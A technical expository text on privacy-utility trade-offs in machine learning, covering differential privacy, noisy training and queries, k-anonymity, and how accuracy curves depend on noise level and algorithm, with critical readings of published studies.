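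In return, Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma's output when it prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. Other researchers have since extracted memorised text from VaultGemma. The model's privacy guarantee doesn't rule this out for text that occurs in many training sequences.

The large loss on trivia makes sense because noise that hides single sequences also hides facts that only a few sequences mention. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them write encyclopedia articles and having another language model check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training data mix as VaultGemma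 but twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when it was trained. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges, but human checkers in a related experiment also found more errors in the private model.

That experiment concerned fine-tuning, in which a service trains an existing model further on its own data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that included new AI topics. Without noise, the share of correct claims on those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. At ε = 16 it reached 33.8%, and at ε = 8 it was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing about the new topics. In a test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. But that training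 set had only about 580 statements, far too few for noisy training to work well.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports measurements from November 2026 that show similar losses on classification tasks for VaultGemma and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of about the same size. Llama sorted 90.1% of news articles into the right one of four topics when fine-tuned without noise, but only 75.3% at ε = 3. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 46.2%, and VaultGemma's fell from 59.9% to 36.3%, barely above the chance level of 33%. Weakening privacy by raising ε from 3 to 8 recovered only about two of the 15 percentage points that Llama had lost on the news articles.

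## The shape of the quality-privacy curve

A quality-privacy curve plots a service's prediction quality against the privacy level for the same data and algorithm. A provider choosing a privacy level needs the whole curve, because a single test gives the accuracy at only one level. The curve can start flat, fall in a straight line or drop steeply from the start, depending on what users distort and how privacy is measured.

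### A formula fitted to two services

In their pricing study, Abu Alsheikh and colleagues proposed a formula for services whose participants send a noisy record with probability r and the true record otherwise:

u(r) = α₁ − α₂ · exp(α₃r)

Here u is the accuracy, and the three α values are positive numbers that differ between services. To find them, the researchers trained each service at several values of r, measured its accuracy, and chose the α values that minimised the sum of squared differences between the formula and the measurements. Because r is inside an exponential, a computer has to start from a guess for the α values and improve it step by step.

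One service uses deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. It learned from 629,145 tweets, and the researchers tested it on another 419,431. The other service recognises the six phone activities. These are the fitted parameters and the accuracy they give:

| Service | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
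|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.822 | 0.004 | 2.813 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| Activities | 0.867 | 0.001 | 4.2 | 86.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 84.4% | 80.0% |

Both services lose about 8% of their accuracy when every record is noisy. Most of this loss occurs as the second half of the records is made noisy. The first half accounts for a fifth of the loss for the tweets and a ninth for the activities.

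Abu Alsheikh and colleagues call this curve convex, but they require its second derivative to be negative, which makes it concave. Their formula falls at an increasing rate, as they intended, so only the word "convex" is wrong.

The published value of α₂ is a more serious problem because it has only one significant digit. For the activities, 0.001 could be rounded from any value between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and at r = 1 the formula multiplies it by 67. The accuracy with fully noisy records could therefore be between 77% and 83%.

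The formula also has no lower limit at chance accuracy. Under very strong noise, accuracy on the tweets should fall to about 50% if both classes are equally common, and then level off, but under the formula it keeps falling faster and faster. The formula fits the two services because the noise was mild enough to keep their accuracy far above chance even at r = 1. The study doesn't report the variance of that noise, and a different variance would have produced a different curve.

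### Why the curve starts flat

Accuracy hardly changes at first because the remaining true records are enough to learn from. At r = 0.5 the activity service still receives about 11,500 true windows, and at r = 0.9 about 2,300. Suppose that limited data lowers a model's accuracy by one percentage point when all its records are true, and that this reduction is inversely proportional to the number of true records. Losing half of the true records then lowers accuracy by one more point, and losing another 40% of the original total lowers it by a further eight.

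*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives some theoretical support for this picture. It proves that, for a standard type of lower bound on the error, n corrupted records are worth at most a fixed fraction of n clean ones, whatever the learning algorithm. If a fully noisy record is worth at most a fraction *a* of a clean one, then a mixture with a noisy share *r* is worth at most 1 − *r* + *ra* clean records per record. This limit falls linearly as *r* rises, but accuracy responds slowly while records are plentiful.

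Missing data produce a similar curve. *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning* (2024) measured how well models performed when a share p of their data was missing, and fitted the formula

score = a · (1 − exp(−λ(1 − p)))

Multiplying this out gives the 2017 formula with p in place of r. The formula explained 99.5% of the variation in scores on a language task, where λ was 3.5, and 95.6% in traffic-signal control, where λ was 7.5. With half the data missing, the fitted scores fall by 15% on the language task and 2% in traffic-signal control.

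The score for missing data, however, drops to zero at p = 1 because nothing remains to learn from, whereas a fully noisy dataset still contains information. But in the traffic experiment, inserting noise reduced performance more than removing data did, and often made performance unstable. A model can ignore gaps if their locations are marked, but noisy records are hard to identify.

The error from training on noisy data also grows slowly at first. In the earlier regression example, the true slope was 2, and the input and its noise both had a variance of 1. If only a share r of the records carry noise, the learned slope is 2/(1 + r). On clean queries, this adds a mean squared error of 0.03 at r = 0.1, 0.44 at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 1. The added error grows slowly at first because it depends on the square of the change in slope, and this would be true even with unlimited data.

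### Noisy queries give a straight line

None of this helps when users distort their queries to a model that is already trained. If a query is noisy with probability r, the expected accuracy is

(1 − r) · accuracy on clean queries + r · accuracy on noisy queries

Accuracy on clean queries and accuracy on noisy queries are both constants, so overall accuracy falls in a straight line as the share of noisy queries, r, rises. The first 10% of noisy queries lower accuracy as much as the last 10%, because one user's clean query doesn't improve the prediction for another user's noisy one. If accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.0% in this way, it would be 83.3% at r = 0.5, compared with 85.9% on the fitted curve for noisy training.

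Abu Alsheikh and colleagues don't state whether they distorted their test data as well as their training data, but the flat start of the curve suggests that they did not. If they had made a tenth of the activity windows noisy in both, the model would have learned almost entirely from clean windows and would probably have coped with noisy test windows no better than a model trained on noisy ones. The model trained on noisy windows, at r = 1, is 6.6 percentage points below the clean accuracy. The noisy tenth of the test data would therefore have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.7 points, but the fitted curve falls by only 0.05. For the tweets, the corresponding figures are 0.6 and 0.13.

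The published curves therefore probably apply to users who send clean queries, and accuracy would be lower if users also distorted their queries. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026) avoids this ambiguity. It corrupts 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training data and tests every model on clean data.

### What the mixing probability leaves out

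The pricing study recommends r = 0.62 for the tweet service, which leaves 38% of the records unaltered. For continuous data such as phone readings, the same r means a δ of at least 1 − r, or 0.38, which is far too large for a serious privacy guarantee.

The protection is even weaker for someone who contributes repeatedly. If one phone contributes ten windows, there is a 99% chance that at least one is unaltered. The volunteer with the fewest windows in the original phone data contributed 60, of which about 23 would arrive unaltered. An observer could often identify the unaltered windows, because independent noise makes successive readings jump about in a way that real movement does not.

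Accuracy barely falls up to r = 0.5 because at least half of the people's records still arrive unprotected, which makes the flat start of the curve less encouraging.

*The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Anonymization*, from 2006, describes how a data holder can better hide true records by deleting some of them at random and inserting invented ones. A record in the published database may therefore not belong to anybody. In a small experiment, the database grew about tenfold, so at most around one record in ten was real. The paper also proves a tight limit on how much privacy and utility any method can combine, and this limit depends on how powerful the attacker is.

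### Accuracy on an ε scale

A simple classifier shows the curve's shape when the privacy parameter ε replaces r. Suppose a trained model receives one feature between 0 and 1 and gives one answer below a threshold and another above it. A user's true value lies a distance m, the margin, from the threshold. The phone adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to this value.

Half the time the noise moves the value away from the threshold, which does no harm. It changes the answer only if it moves the value towards the threshold by more than m, which happens with probability ½·exp(−mε). If the model answers the true value correctly, its expected accuracy on the noisy one is therefore

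1 − ½ · exp(−mε)

Real users have different margins. If their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, averaging over all the margins gives an accuracy of 1 − (1 − exp(−ε/2))/ε. The two formulas give:

| ε | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every margin 0.3 | 50.1% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Margins from 0 to 0.5 | 50.1% | 51.2% | 60.7% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

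Accuracy approaches 100% much more slowly when queries have mixed margins, because those very close to the threshold need a very large ε. When ε is large, the remaining error is about 1/ε.

The shape of the curve depends on whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. On a linear axis, the curve for a margin of 0.3 is steepest at zero and then flattens. Raising ε from 0 to 1 adds 13 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds less than one. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the four steps in the table add about 1, 11, 35 and 2 points. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at ε = 1/m, or 3.3, where the accuracy is 82%.

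A graph of accuracy against the noise scale 1/ε has a third shape. Accuracy stays near 100% while the noise is small compared with the margin, then drops and levels off at 50%.

Researchers often look for the value of ε at which accuracy begins to recover, as in the 2020 comparison of noise in three places. Such turning points appear because ε is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the threshold classifier's curve has no turning point, because its accuracy rises fastest when ε is just above zero.

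*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that an S-shape is a fundamental feature of the trade-off. For logistic regression with noise added to the trained parameters, it derives a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve with one bend sharper than the other. A symmetrical sigmoid also fitted this theoretical curve well. The two formulas fitted results for a 100-class image classifier about equally well, so those results can't show which is right. The threshold classifier is a counterexample to the claim that the S-shape is fundamental, unless the axis is logarithmic.

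### Errors that fall as 1/ε

Accuracy can't rise above 100% and usually doesn't fall far below chance, so its curve has to flatten at both ends. Root-mean-square error has no upper limit, so it can keep growing as noise increases. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal write that utility under Laplace noise decreases linearly with 1/ε, which is right for root-mean-square error but not for accuracy.

An experiment on electricity use shows the pattern clearly. Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, trained a linear regression to predict a London household's average consumption from its averages on the previous 16 days. They treated the training data, from 3,000 households, as public and left them undistorted. They then sent the model noisy queries from 2,447 other households. The errors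 with plain Laplace noise, in kilowatt-hours per half-hour, were:

| ε | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 17.63 | 8.82 | 4.41 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Doubling ε halves the error almost exactly. A linear regression multiplies each of the 16 values by a weight and adds the results, so the noise in its prediction is a weighted sum of the noise in the values. The noise in each value is proportional to 1/ε, so the noise in the prediction is too.

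At ε = 0.5, the typical error is about 250 times as large as without noise, equivalent to a continuous load of 35 kilowatts, which is implausibly high for a home. Even at ε = 10, the error is nearly 13 times the original. Another method in the same test had an error of about 0.19 at every ε from 0.5 to 5, which suggests that it predicted something close to the average regardless of the query. If so, at ε = 10 the household's noisy data were worse than no data.

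Even without noise, the model's own error remains. If the error due to noise continues to fall in proportion to 1/ε, it reaches 0.07, about the same as the model's own error, at an ε of about 130. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, so it would still be 40% higher than without noise. Limiting the increase to 10% would take an ε of about 280.

A provider could also cap the error by limiting predictions to a plausible range. This would remove the absurd errors at low ε, but the predictions would still contain little information about the household.

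### Flat stretches and sudden drops

Experiments usually cover only part of the curve, and if that part is flat, there can seem to be no trade-off. Ha and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes. It was 83.7% accurate without noise. With plain Laplace noise in its 64 input features, its accuracy stayed near the chance level of 10%, at 10.0% for ε = 0.5 and 12.5% for ε = 10. Weakening privacy over this range barely improves accuracy, because the whole range lies at the bottom of the curve.

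In *Investigating Trade-offs in Utility, Fairness and Differential Privacy in Neural Networks*, Pannekoek and Spigler (2021) trained a small neural network with noisy gradients to predict whether people in the Adult census data had high incomes. Its accuracy stayed at about 84% from ε = 0.1 to ε = 100, nearly the same as without noise. Always predicting the more common income class would have been right 75.4% of the time.

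This flat curve would lie entirely at the top, but there is some reason to doubt it. At ε = 0.1, the private network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points between training runs, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary network. Strong noise should have made the runs differ more. The program may not have added all the noise it should have.

Pannekoek and Spigler cite an earlier private logistic regression on the same data that was 62.6% accurate at ε = 0.1 and 83.0% accurate at ε = 100. At ε = 0.1 it did worse than always predicting the most common class, so a formula in which accuracy levels off exactly at that baseline would not fit these results either.

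Carvalho, Moniz and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards a Data Privacy-Predictive Performance Trade-off* that earlier studies generally found that de-identified data could maintain predictive performance in specific applications. Their own tests of many privacy techniques and learning algorithms showed that performance fell further as the risk of re-identification decreased.

Coarsening can make the curve jagged. *k-Anonymity in Practice* (2021) trained classifiers on data anonymised in four ways. Accuracy generally fell as k rose, and the amount of suppression allowed had no clear effect. With two of the methods, though, accuracy varied strongly from one k to the next. These methods use rules of thumb to group similar records, and a slightly larger k can produce quite different groups. A third method, Mondrian, gave steadier results. When accuracy varies this much between values of k, a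 provider can't safely estimate it at k = 10 from results at k = 5 and k = 20.

### Whether privacy and utility are comparable

Even a complete curve does not show which point to choose. One way to decide is to measure the privacy gained and the accuracy lost in the same unit and compare them. Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) tried this with published datasets in *The Cost of Privacy* and found that even slightly better privacy protection made the data nearly worthless for prediction.

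They studied the coarsening and suppression of quasi-identifiers, details such as age and sex that an attacker may already know about a person. Their baseline dataset omitted either the quasi-identifiers or the sensitive attribute, so nobody could link the two. They measured privacy loss as how many percentage points more accurately an attacker could guess the sensitive attribute with the published data than with the baseline. Utility gain was the corresponding improvement in a researcher's classifier.

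In one test on the Adult data, the sensitive attribute was occupation and the quasi-identifiers were age, sex and race. An attacker could guess 13.3% of occupations correctly from the baseline data and 10.3 percentage points more from the original data. K-anonymity reduced this gain only to 9.6 points at k = 10 and 8.9 points at k = 1,000, so even groups of at least a thousand people gave little protection.

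In this test, the researcher had to predict marital status. The best classifier was 69.30% accurate without the occupations and 69.52% accurate with the complete original data, so publishing everything would have improved accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points. Brickell and Shmatikov acknowledge that this small gap makes their result unsurprising. It also weakens the claim that anonymisation destroyed the data's utility, because the occupations had almost no utility for this task.

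Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, objected to Brickell and Shmatikov's comparison of privacy loss with utility gain. If the attacker and the researcher start with the same knowledge, use the same methods and want the same information, they learn the same amount, so privacy loss always equals utility gain. Brickell and Shmatikov avoided this tie by giving the researcher extra attributes that the attacker lacked. When the sensitive attribute was marital status, the researcher could predict it from the baseline data with 58.3% accuracy, compared with the attacker's 46.6%, and so had less to gain. Li and Li argue that the pessimistic conclusion follows from this set-up and required no experiment.

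They also argue that the same fact can matter very differently for privacy and for utility. Suppose a dataset reveals that half the people near a small town have cancer. This harms the residents' privacy, but it may also lead investigators to a source of pollution. If a dataset instead reveals that one of two particular people has cancer, each again has a 50% chance of having it, but researchers learn nothing useful.

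Privacy has to hold for each person, while utility adds up over everything researchers learn. Li and Li cite the search logs that the internet company AOL published, then withdrew after reporters identified a single user. Averaging privacy over all users would have hidden that failure. False conclusions also affect privacy and utility differently, because a wrong inference about someone's health can harm that person but has no research value.

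Li and Li propose treating the choice like an investment, where risk and return have different units. A data publisher plots the privacy loss and utility loss of each possible dataset, and discards any dataset if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining datasets form the efficient frontier, and the publisher chooses among them according to how much privacy loss is acceptable.

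Privacy loss was measured for the worst-affected person, on a scale that reached 0.69 for a fully exposed rare occupation. Utility loss was the average error in the distribution of occupations within large groups. Removing all quasi-identifiers gave a utility loss of 0.05 and no privacy loss. k-anonymity with k = 5,000 gave a utility loss of 0.029 and a privacy loss of 0.086, so it kept about 40% of the information that removing the quasi-identifiers would have destroyed. t-closeness, which keeps the distribution of sensitive values in each group close to the overall one, did better than k-anonymity.

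Li and Li are right that a percentage point of privacy and a percentage point of accuracy are not interchangeable, but one part of the original argument does not depend on comparing the two. If deleting a column gives equally accurate predictions and better privacy than coarsening the data, coarsening is pointless. Li and Li also left classification out of their test, arguing that protecting a sensitive attribute limits how well anyone can predict it. Their more favourable results concern statistics about large groups, so they do not refute the pessimistic findings for prediction services.

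Later papers differ in whether they combine privacy and utility into one score. *General Confidentiality and Utility Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2020) compares k-anonymity, differential privacy and several kinds of noise on common scales, but scores confidentiality and utility separately. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014) measures benefits and privacy losses in the same units and optimises a single number. This makes it easier to choose a trade-off, but the result depends on how much weight the method gives to privacy.

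### Where a provider's profit peaks

The 2017 pricing study also reduces the choice to one number, the provider's profit. Its model has M potential customers and N participants who supply data. Each customer has a maximum price, spread evenly between 0 and 1, for a service of perfect quality, and will pay a share u of that price if the accuracy is u. The most profitable fee is then u/2, at which half the customers subscribe. The provider pays each participant c for true data and nothing for noisy data, so the expected profit is

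M · u(r)/4 − N · c · (1 − r)

For the tweet service, Abu Alsheikh and colleagues set M = 1,000, N = 100 and c = 0.2. They report a maximum profit of 195.5 at r = 0.62, with a fee of 0.406. However, the profit calculated from their published curve peaks at 192.3, at r = 0.70. Rounding of the parameters could put the peak anywhere from r = 0.66 to 0.74, so it doesn't explain the difference. The reported figures are closer to the model's results for the study's other tweet service, a random forest (a profit of 196.1 at r = 0.64), so the researchers may have mixed up the two fits.

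Profit peaks between the extremes because the quality-privacy curve starts flat. Each additional noisy record saves the same payment, but the first ones hardly reduce accuracy. Profit rises from 184.5 at r = 0 to its maximum at r = 0.70, then falls to 188.8 at r = 1 as the loss of subscription income outweighs the savings.

If accuracy instead fell in a straight line between the same endpoints, profit would also change in a straight line and would be highest at one endpoint, here r = 1. Profit would also be highest at an endpoint if accuracy dropped steeply at first and then flattened. A provider that assumed the wrong shape could therefore choose a very different privacy level, even if it had measured both endpoints correctly.

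Privacy has no value of its own in the model. Customers care only about accuracy and the fee, and the provider uses noisy data only because they are free. The best r therefore depends heavily on the number of customers. Above about 7,100 customers, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula's maximum is at r = 0, and the provider would pay all 100 participants for their true data.

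## Why algorithms lose different amounts at the same privacy level

The quality-privacy curve depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the data. The pricing study by Abu Alsheikh and colleagues contains a clean example. Besides the deep-learning service that judges tweets, the researchers built one that uses a random forest, with the same training and test tweets and the same values of r. The forest's fitted parameters are α₁ = 0.856, α₂ = 0.013 and α₃ = 1.861, which give the second row below:

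| Algorithm | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 81.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest | 84.3% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 80.4% | 77.2% |

The forest is more accurate than the network throughout but loses slightly more accuracy, 7.1 percentage points compared with 6.3. Rounding in α₂ means the network's loss could be anywhere from 5.5 to 7.0 points and the forest's from 6.8 to 7.3, so the totals may be almost equal. The two differ more clearly in how their losses grow with r. At r = 0.5 the forest has lost 2.0 points and the network 1.2, but above about r = 0.8 the network loses accuracy faster.

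The study attributes the difference to the algorithms but does not identify which of their properties cause it. Likely causes are how many features a model combines, how closely it fits individual training records, and how well its assumptions match the noise.

### One feature or many

Suppose users belong to one of two classes, whose true values are +0.5 and −0.5 on each of 25 features. Users add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature of a query, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.4 per feature. Consider three models:

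- One tests whether a single feature is above zero.
- Another tests whether the average of all 25 features is above zero.
- The last tests each feature separately and takes a majority vote, much as a random forest does with its trees.

Without noise, all three are always right. With noise, the single test is right 75% of the time. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the averaging model is right 99.3% of the time. The vote is right 99.7% of the time.

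However, a query with 25 features at ε = 1.4 each has a total ε of 35. If users keep the total at 1.4, each feature needs 25 times as much noise. Averaging reduces that noise only fivefold, and accuracy falls to 54%. Users of the single-test model can send just the one feature and use the whole ε on it, so that model stays at 75% accuracy and is now the most accurate.

| Model | ε = 1.4 for each feature | ε = 1.4 split over all 25 features | ε = 1.4 split over the features the model uses |
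|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 75% | 51% | 75% |
| Average | 99.3% | 54% | 54% |
| Vote | 99.7% | 56% | 56% |

In the middle column, users distort all 25 features before anyone chooses a model, and the single test again comes last. A model that needs few features therefore has an advantage only if the service collects fewer features as a result.

With Gaussian noise, the single test and the average would be equally accurate at the same total privacy level, because the noise in each feature would grow only fivefold and averaging would cancel that increase.

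The example favors the single test because one feature contains all the information. In practice, dropping features usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it can still be worthwhile. In the electricity experiment of Ha and colleagues, households sent averages for 16 days, and the typical error at ε = 1 was 8.8 kilowatt-hours per half-hour. If the households spread the noise evenly over the 16 values and the regression weights add up to about one, using a single day would reduce the error caused by noise to 2.2 kilowatt-hours or less, which is still about 30 times the error without noise.

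Voting also helps less if the trees rely on the same few features, because noise in one feature then causes errors in many trees at once. In Zheng and Hu's stroke experiment, where only two features were noisy, logistic regression tolerated the noise better than the random forest, which has a less regular decision boundary.

### Memorising noisy records

Some algorithms reproduce individual training records, including their errors. The nearest-neighbour method is an extreme case because it gives each query the label of the most similar training record. If people randomise yes-or-no labels at ε = 1, that label is wrong 27% of the time, so the method is right only 73% of the time even where all the true labels agree. Under the same conditions, a majority vote among the 25 nearest records is right 99.3% of the time.

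On undistorted data the ranking can be reversed, because the ability to pick up small patterns, a weakness with noisy data, becomes an advantage. Suppose ten windows from people who walk with a cane lie close together, surrounded by windows with a different label. The nearest-neighbour method classifies new queries in this cluster correctly, but a vote among 25 neighbours gets them wrong, because at least 15 of the 25 come from outside the cluster.

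Noise in the features has a similar effect, because a "walking" record that noise moves into the region where "jogging" records lie acts like a wrong label there. A decision tree that keeps splitting until each leaf (end point) contains a single label will build a small "walking" region around that record. A forest of such trees averages out part of the error, because each tree is usually trained on a different random selection of the records.

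Memorising noise may explain why the forest in the tweet study loses accuracy sooner than the network. But large neural networks can memorise it too, and the study doesn't describe either model in enough detail to test this explanation.

### Assumptions that fit the noise

The shape of the noise can also change which algorithm does best. In the 25-feature example with noise of standard deviation 1, the vote was slightly more accurate than the average under Laplace noise. Under Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, the vote was right 97.8% of the time and the average 99.4%. Laplace noise produces more values close to zero and more very large ones than Gaussian noise does. A single very large error changes only one vote but can push the average across the threshold.

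Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class, which is rarely true of real data. If two features are nearly identical, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice. Adding independent noise to each feature weakens the correlations between them, which makes the assumption more accurate. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.45 if the noise has the same variance as the features, and to 0.04 if it has 24 times their variance, as Laplace noise does for an evenly spread feature at ε = 1. Algorithms that rely on correlations lose that information, which naive Bayes ignores anyway. This may be one reason why naive Bayes lost less accuracy than the neural network when Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis trained both on noisy records.

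Naive Bayes can also fail badly, because noise widens the bell curves it fits to the features. Without a correction, it treats the extra width as real variation between people. Measurements on medical data suggest how much this can reduce accuracy.

### Four algorithms on the same patient data

*Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (Mangala, Rangwala and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms on data from 2,139 patients in an AIDS drug trial. The models used 23 features to predict whether a patient's treatment had failed. The researchers trained the models on 834 patients, half with each outcome, and tested them on 428 others.

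The paper describes private versions of the algorithms that add noise in different places. Logistic regression receives it in its gradients, the random forest in its leaves, and K-means in the centres of its clusters. For naive Bayes, it goes into either the counts or the feature values. Results from these versions would mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of where the noise enters. In the experiments, however, Mangala and colleagues say they added noise to the training records for all four algorithms, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in percent, at the stated values of ε:

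| Algorithm | Noise | No noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Laplace | 84.8 | 63.2 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 83.6 |
| Logistic regression | Gaussian | 84.8 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| Random forest | Laplace | 85.0 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 83.2 |
| Random forest | Gaussian | 85.0 | 52.4 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 48.4 | 56.4 | 63.0 |
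| Naive Bayes | Laplace | 80.8 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 75.7 | 80.0 |
| Naive Bayes | Gaussian | 80.8 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.7 | 70.5 |
| K-means | Laplace | 54.9 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| K-means | Gaussian | 54.9 | 42.1 | 38.6 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

No single number describes how sensitive an algorithm is to noise, because the algorithms rank differently at different values of ε. Without noise, logistic regression and the random forest are almost equally accurate. With Laplace noise, logistic regression is ahead by 10 points at ε = 1, though the forest's results there vary by 20 points between runs. The forest is ahead by about 5 points at ε = 2 and ε = 3. Naive Bayes loses the least accuracy of the three supervised methods at ε = 10 (1%) but the most at ε = 2 (29%).

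The forest probably fit little of the noise because Mangala and colleagues limited its trees to five levels and required at least ten training records in each leaf. A forest with fully grown trees might have lost more accuracy.

K-means loses almost no accuracy with Laplace noise because it had learned almost nothing from the original data. It groups similar records without using the outcomes, and the researchers matched its two groups to the outcomes as well as they could. With Gaussian noise at ε = 10, it reached 110% of its original accuracy, but its results varied by 8 points between runs, so the gain is probably due to chance.

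Since 75.7% of the test patients had the same outcome, a model that always predicts that outcome would be more accurate than logistic regression with Laplace noise at ε = 2. But the models trained on equal numbers of both outcomes, so their training data didn't favour the more common one. A model that learned nothing could score anywhere from 24.3% to 75.7%.

At ε = 0.5, Naive Bayes apparently predicted the same outcome for every patient within each run. Its accuracy averaged 55.1% with a standard deviation of 28.2 points, exactly the figures that would result if it predicted the common outcome for everyone in three runs and the rare one for everyone in the other two. The widths of its bell curves can explain this. At that privacy level, the Laplace noise is about 18 times as large as the normal variation in a feature, so the curves for both outcomes are very wide and all real patients lie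 near their centres, where narrower curves are higher. The model therefore predicts whichever outcome happens to get slightly narrower curves overall.

### Equal ε but unequal noise

Mangala and colleagues conclude that Laplace noise suits supervised algorithms better than Gaussian noise, and suggest that its heavier tails preserve the decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that they added less Laplace noise. At the same stated ε, their Gaussian noise had 3.4 times the standard deviation. They acknowledge that the Laplace noise was too small for its stated privacy level and that the true ε was about 4.8 times as high. Correctly scaled Laplace noise would have had 1.4 times the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

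The results are different when compared at equal noise strength. Gaussian noise at a stated ε of 10 is about as strong as Laplace noise at a stated ε of 3. At these settings, the type of noise made hardly any difference to logistic regression, which was 77.8% accurate with Gaussian noise and 77.2% with Laplace noise. The forest was 63.0% accurate with Gaussian noise and 81.7% with Laplace noise. This fits the voting example, in which threshold tests worked better with Laplace noise, but the forest's Gaussian result varied by 20 points between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

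The researchers also tested a weighted mixture of the two types of noise. For the supervised algorithms, putting more weight on the Laplace part usually raised accuracy. The researchers present this as a reason to adapt the mixture to the data, but more Laplace weight also meant less noise overall. For logistic regression at ε = 5, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 78.7% as the Laplace weight rose from 0.3 to 0.7, while the standard deviation of the noise fell by about half.

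The study's main recommendation is to use Laplace noise with an ε of at least 5. By its own correction, an ε of 5 is therefore a true ε of about 24. Even this is probably too low, because the researchers scaled down long records so that none lay more than 6.47 from the centre, and set the noise by that distance. Two records on opposite sides of the centre can be twice that distance apart, which would double the corrected ε.

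### Rankings on clean and distorted data

Qin and Bai trained four classifiers on the same kind of simulated data, with noise in both the features and the labels. Each person had four features and a label, and each of these five values received a fifth of ε, so at ε = 1 a label was correct only 55% of the time.

Distance-weighted discrimination, which places a straight boundary according to how far all the training records lie from it, was the most accurate of the four classifiers on clean data. With 50 training records, its error rate was 10.6%, compared with 11.2% for a support vector machine, 11.5% for a method based on conjugate gradients (which builds up its weights step by step) and 12.3% for logistic regression. Noise affected distance-weighted discrimination the most and the conjugate-gradient method the least.

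The least affected method was still unreliable. At small ε, its error rate ranged from about 10% to 90% between repetitions, while the error rates of the other methods stayed near 50%. An error rate of 90% means the model found roughly the right boundary but swapped the two classes. A user could not tell which kind of model the service had trained. Qin and Bai attribute the differences between the methods to intrinsic properties of the classifiers and don't investigate further.

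Distortions other than added noise also affect algorithms unequally. *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (2025) trained several algorithms on anonymised versions of the Adult census data. In most settings, F1 fell significantly for decision trees, random forests and logistic regression. Logistic regression adds up features while trees test them against thresholds, so that difference alone cannot explain why F1 fell.

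The amount of data also matters. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) compares three algorithms on 33 datasets under central differential privacy. Two are logistic regression and a neural network trained with noise. The third, PrivTab, is a model already trained on millions of simulated datasets with privacy noise. It reads a new dataset once and makes predictions from a noisy summary of it.

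The study measures privacy with μ, and a larger μ means less privacy. An attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether a record was in the data can be right at most 52% of the time at μ = 0.1 and 62% at μ = 0.6. PrivTab was the most accurate under strong and moderate privacy, and the neural network matched it only above about μ = 0.6. PrivTab's lead over the network was largest on small datasets, while its lead over logistic regression generally grew with the size of the dataset. A network can learn more complicated patterns than logistic regression, but it needs enough data to distinguish them from noise.

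### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of algorithms depends on whether the service has already collected the distorted data. If it has, every algorithm should receive the same distorted records. If the service has yet to decide what to collect, each algorithm should have the same total ε and be free to request only the features it needs. As the 25-feature example shows, the most accurate algorithm can differ between the two comparisons. In both cases, the noise must match the stated ε, and the same kind of privacy guarantee must apply to everyone.

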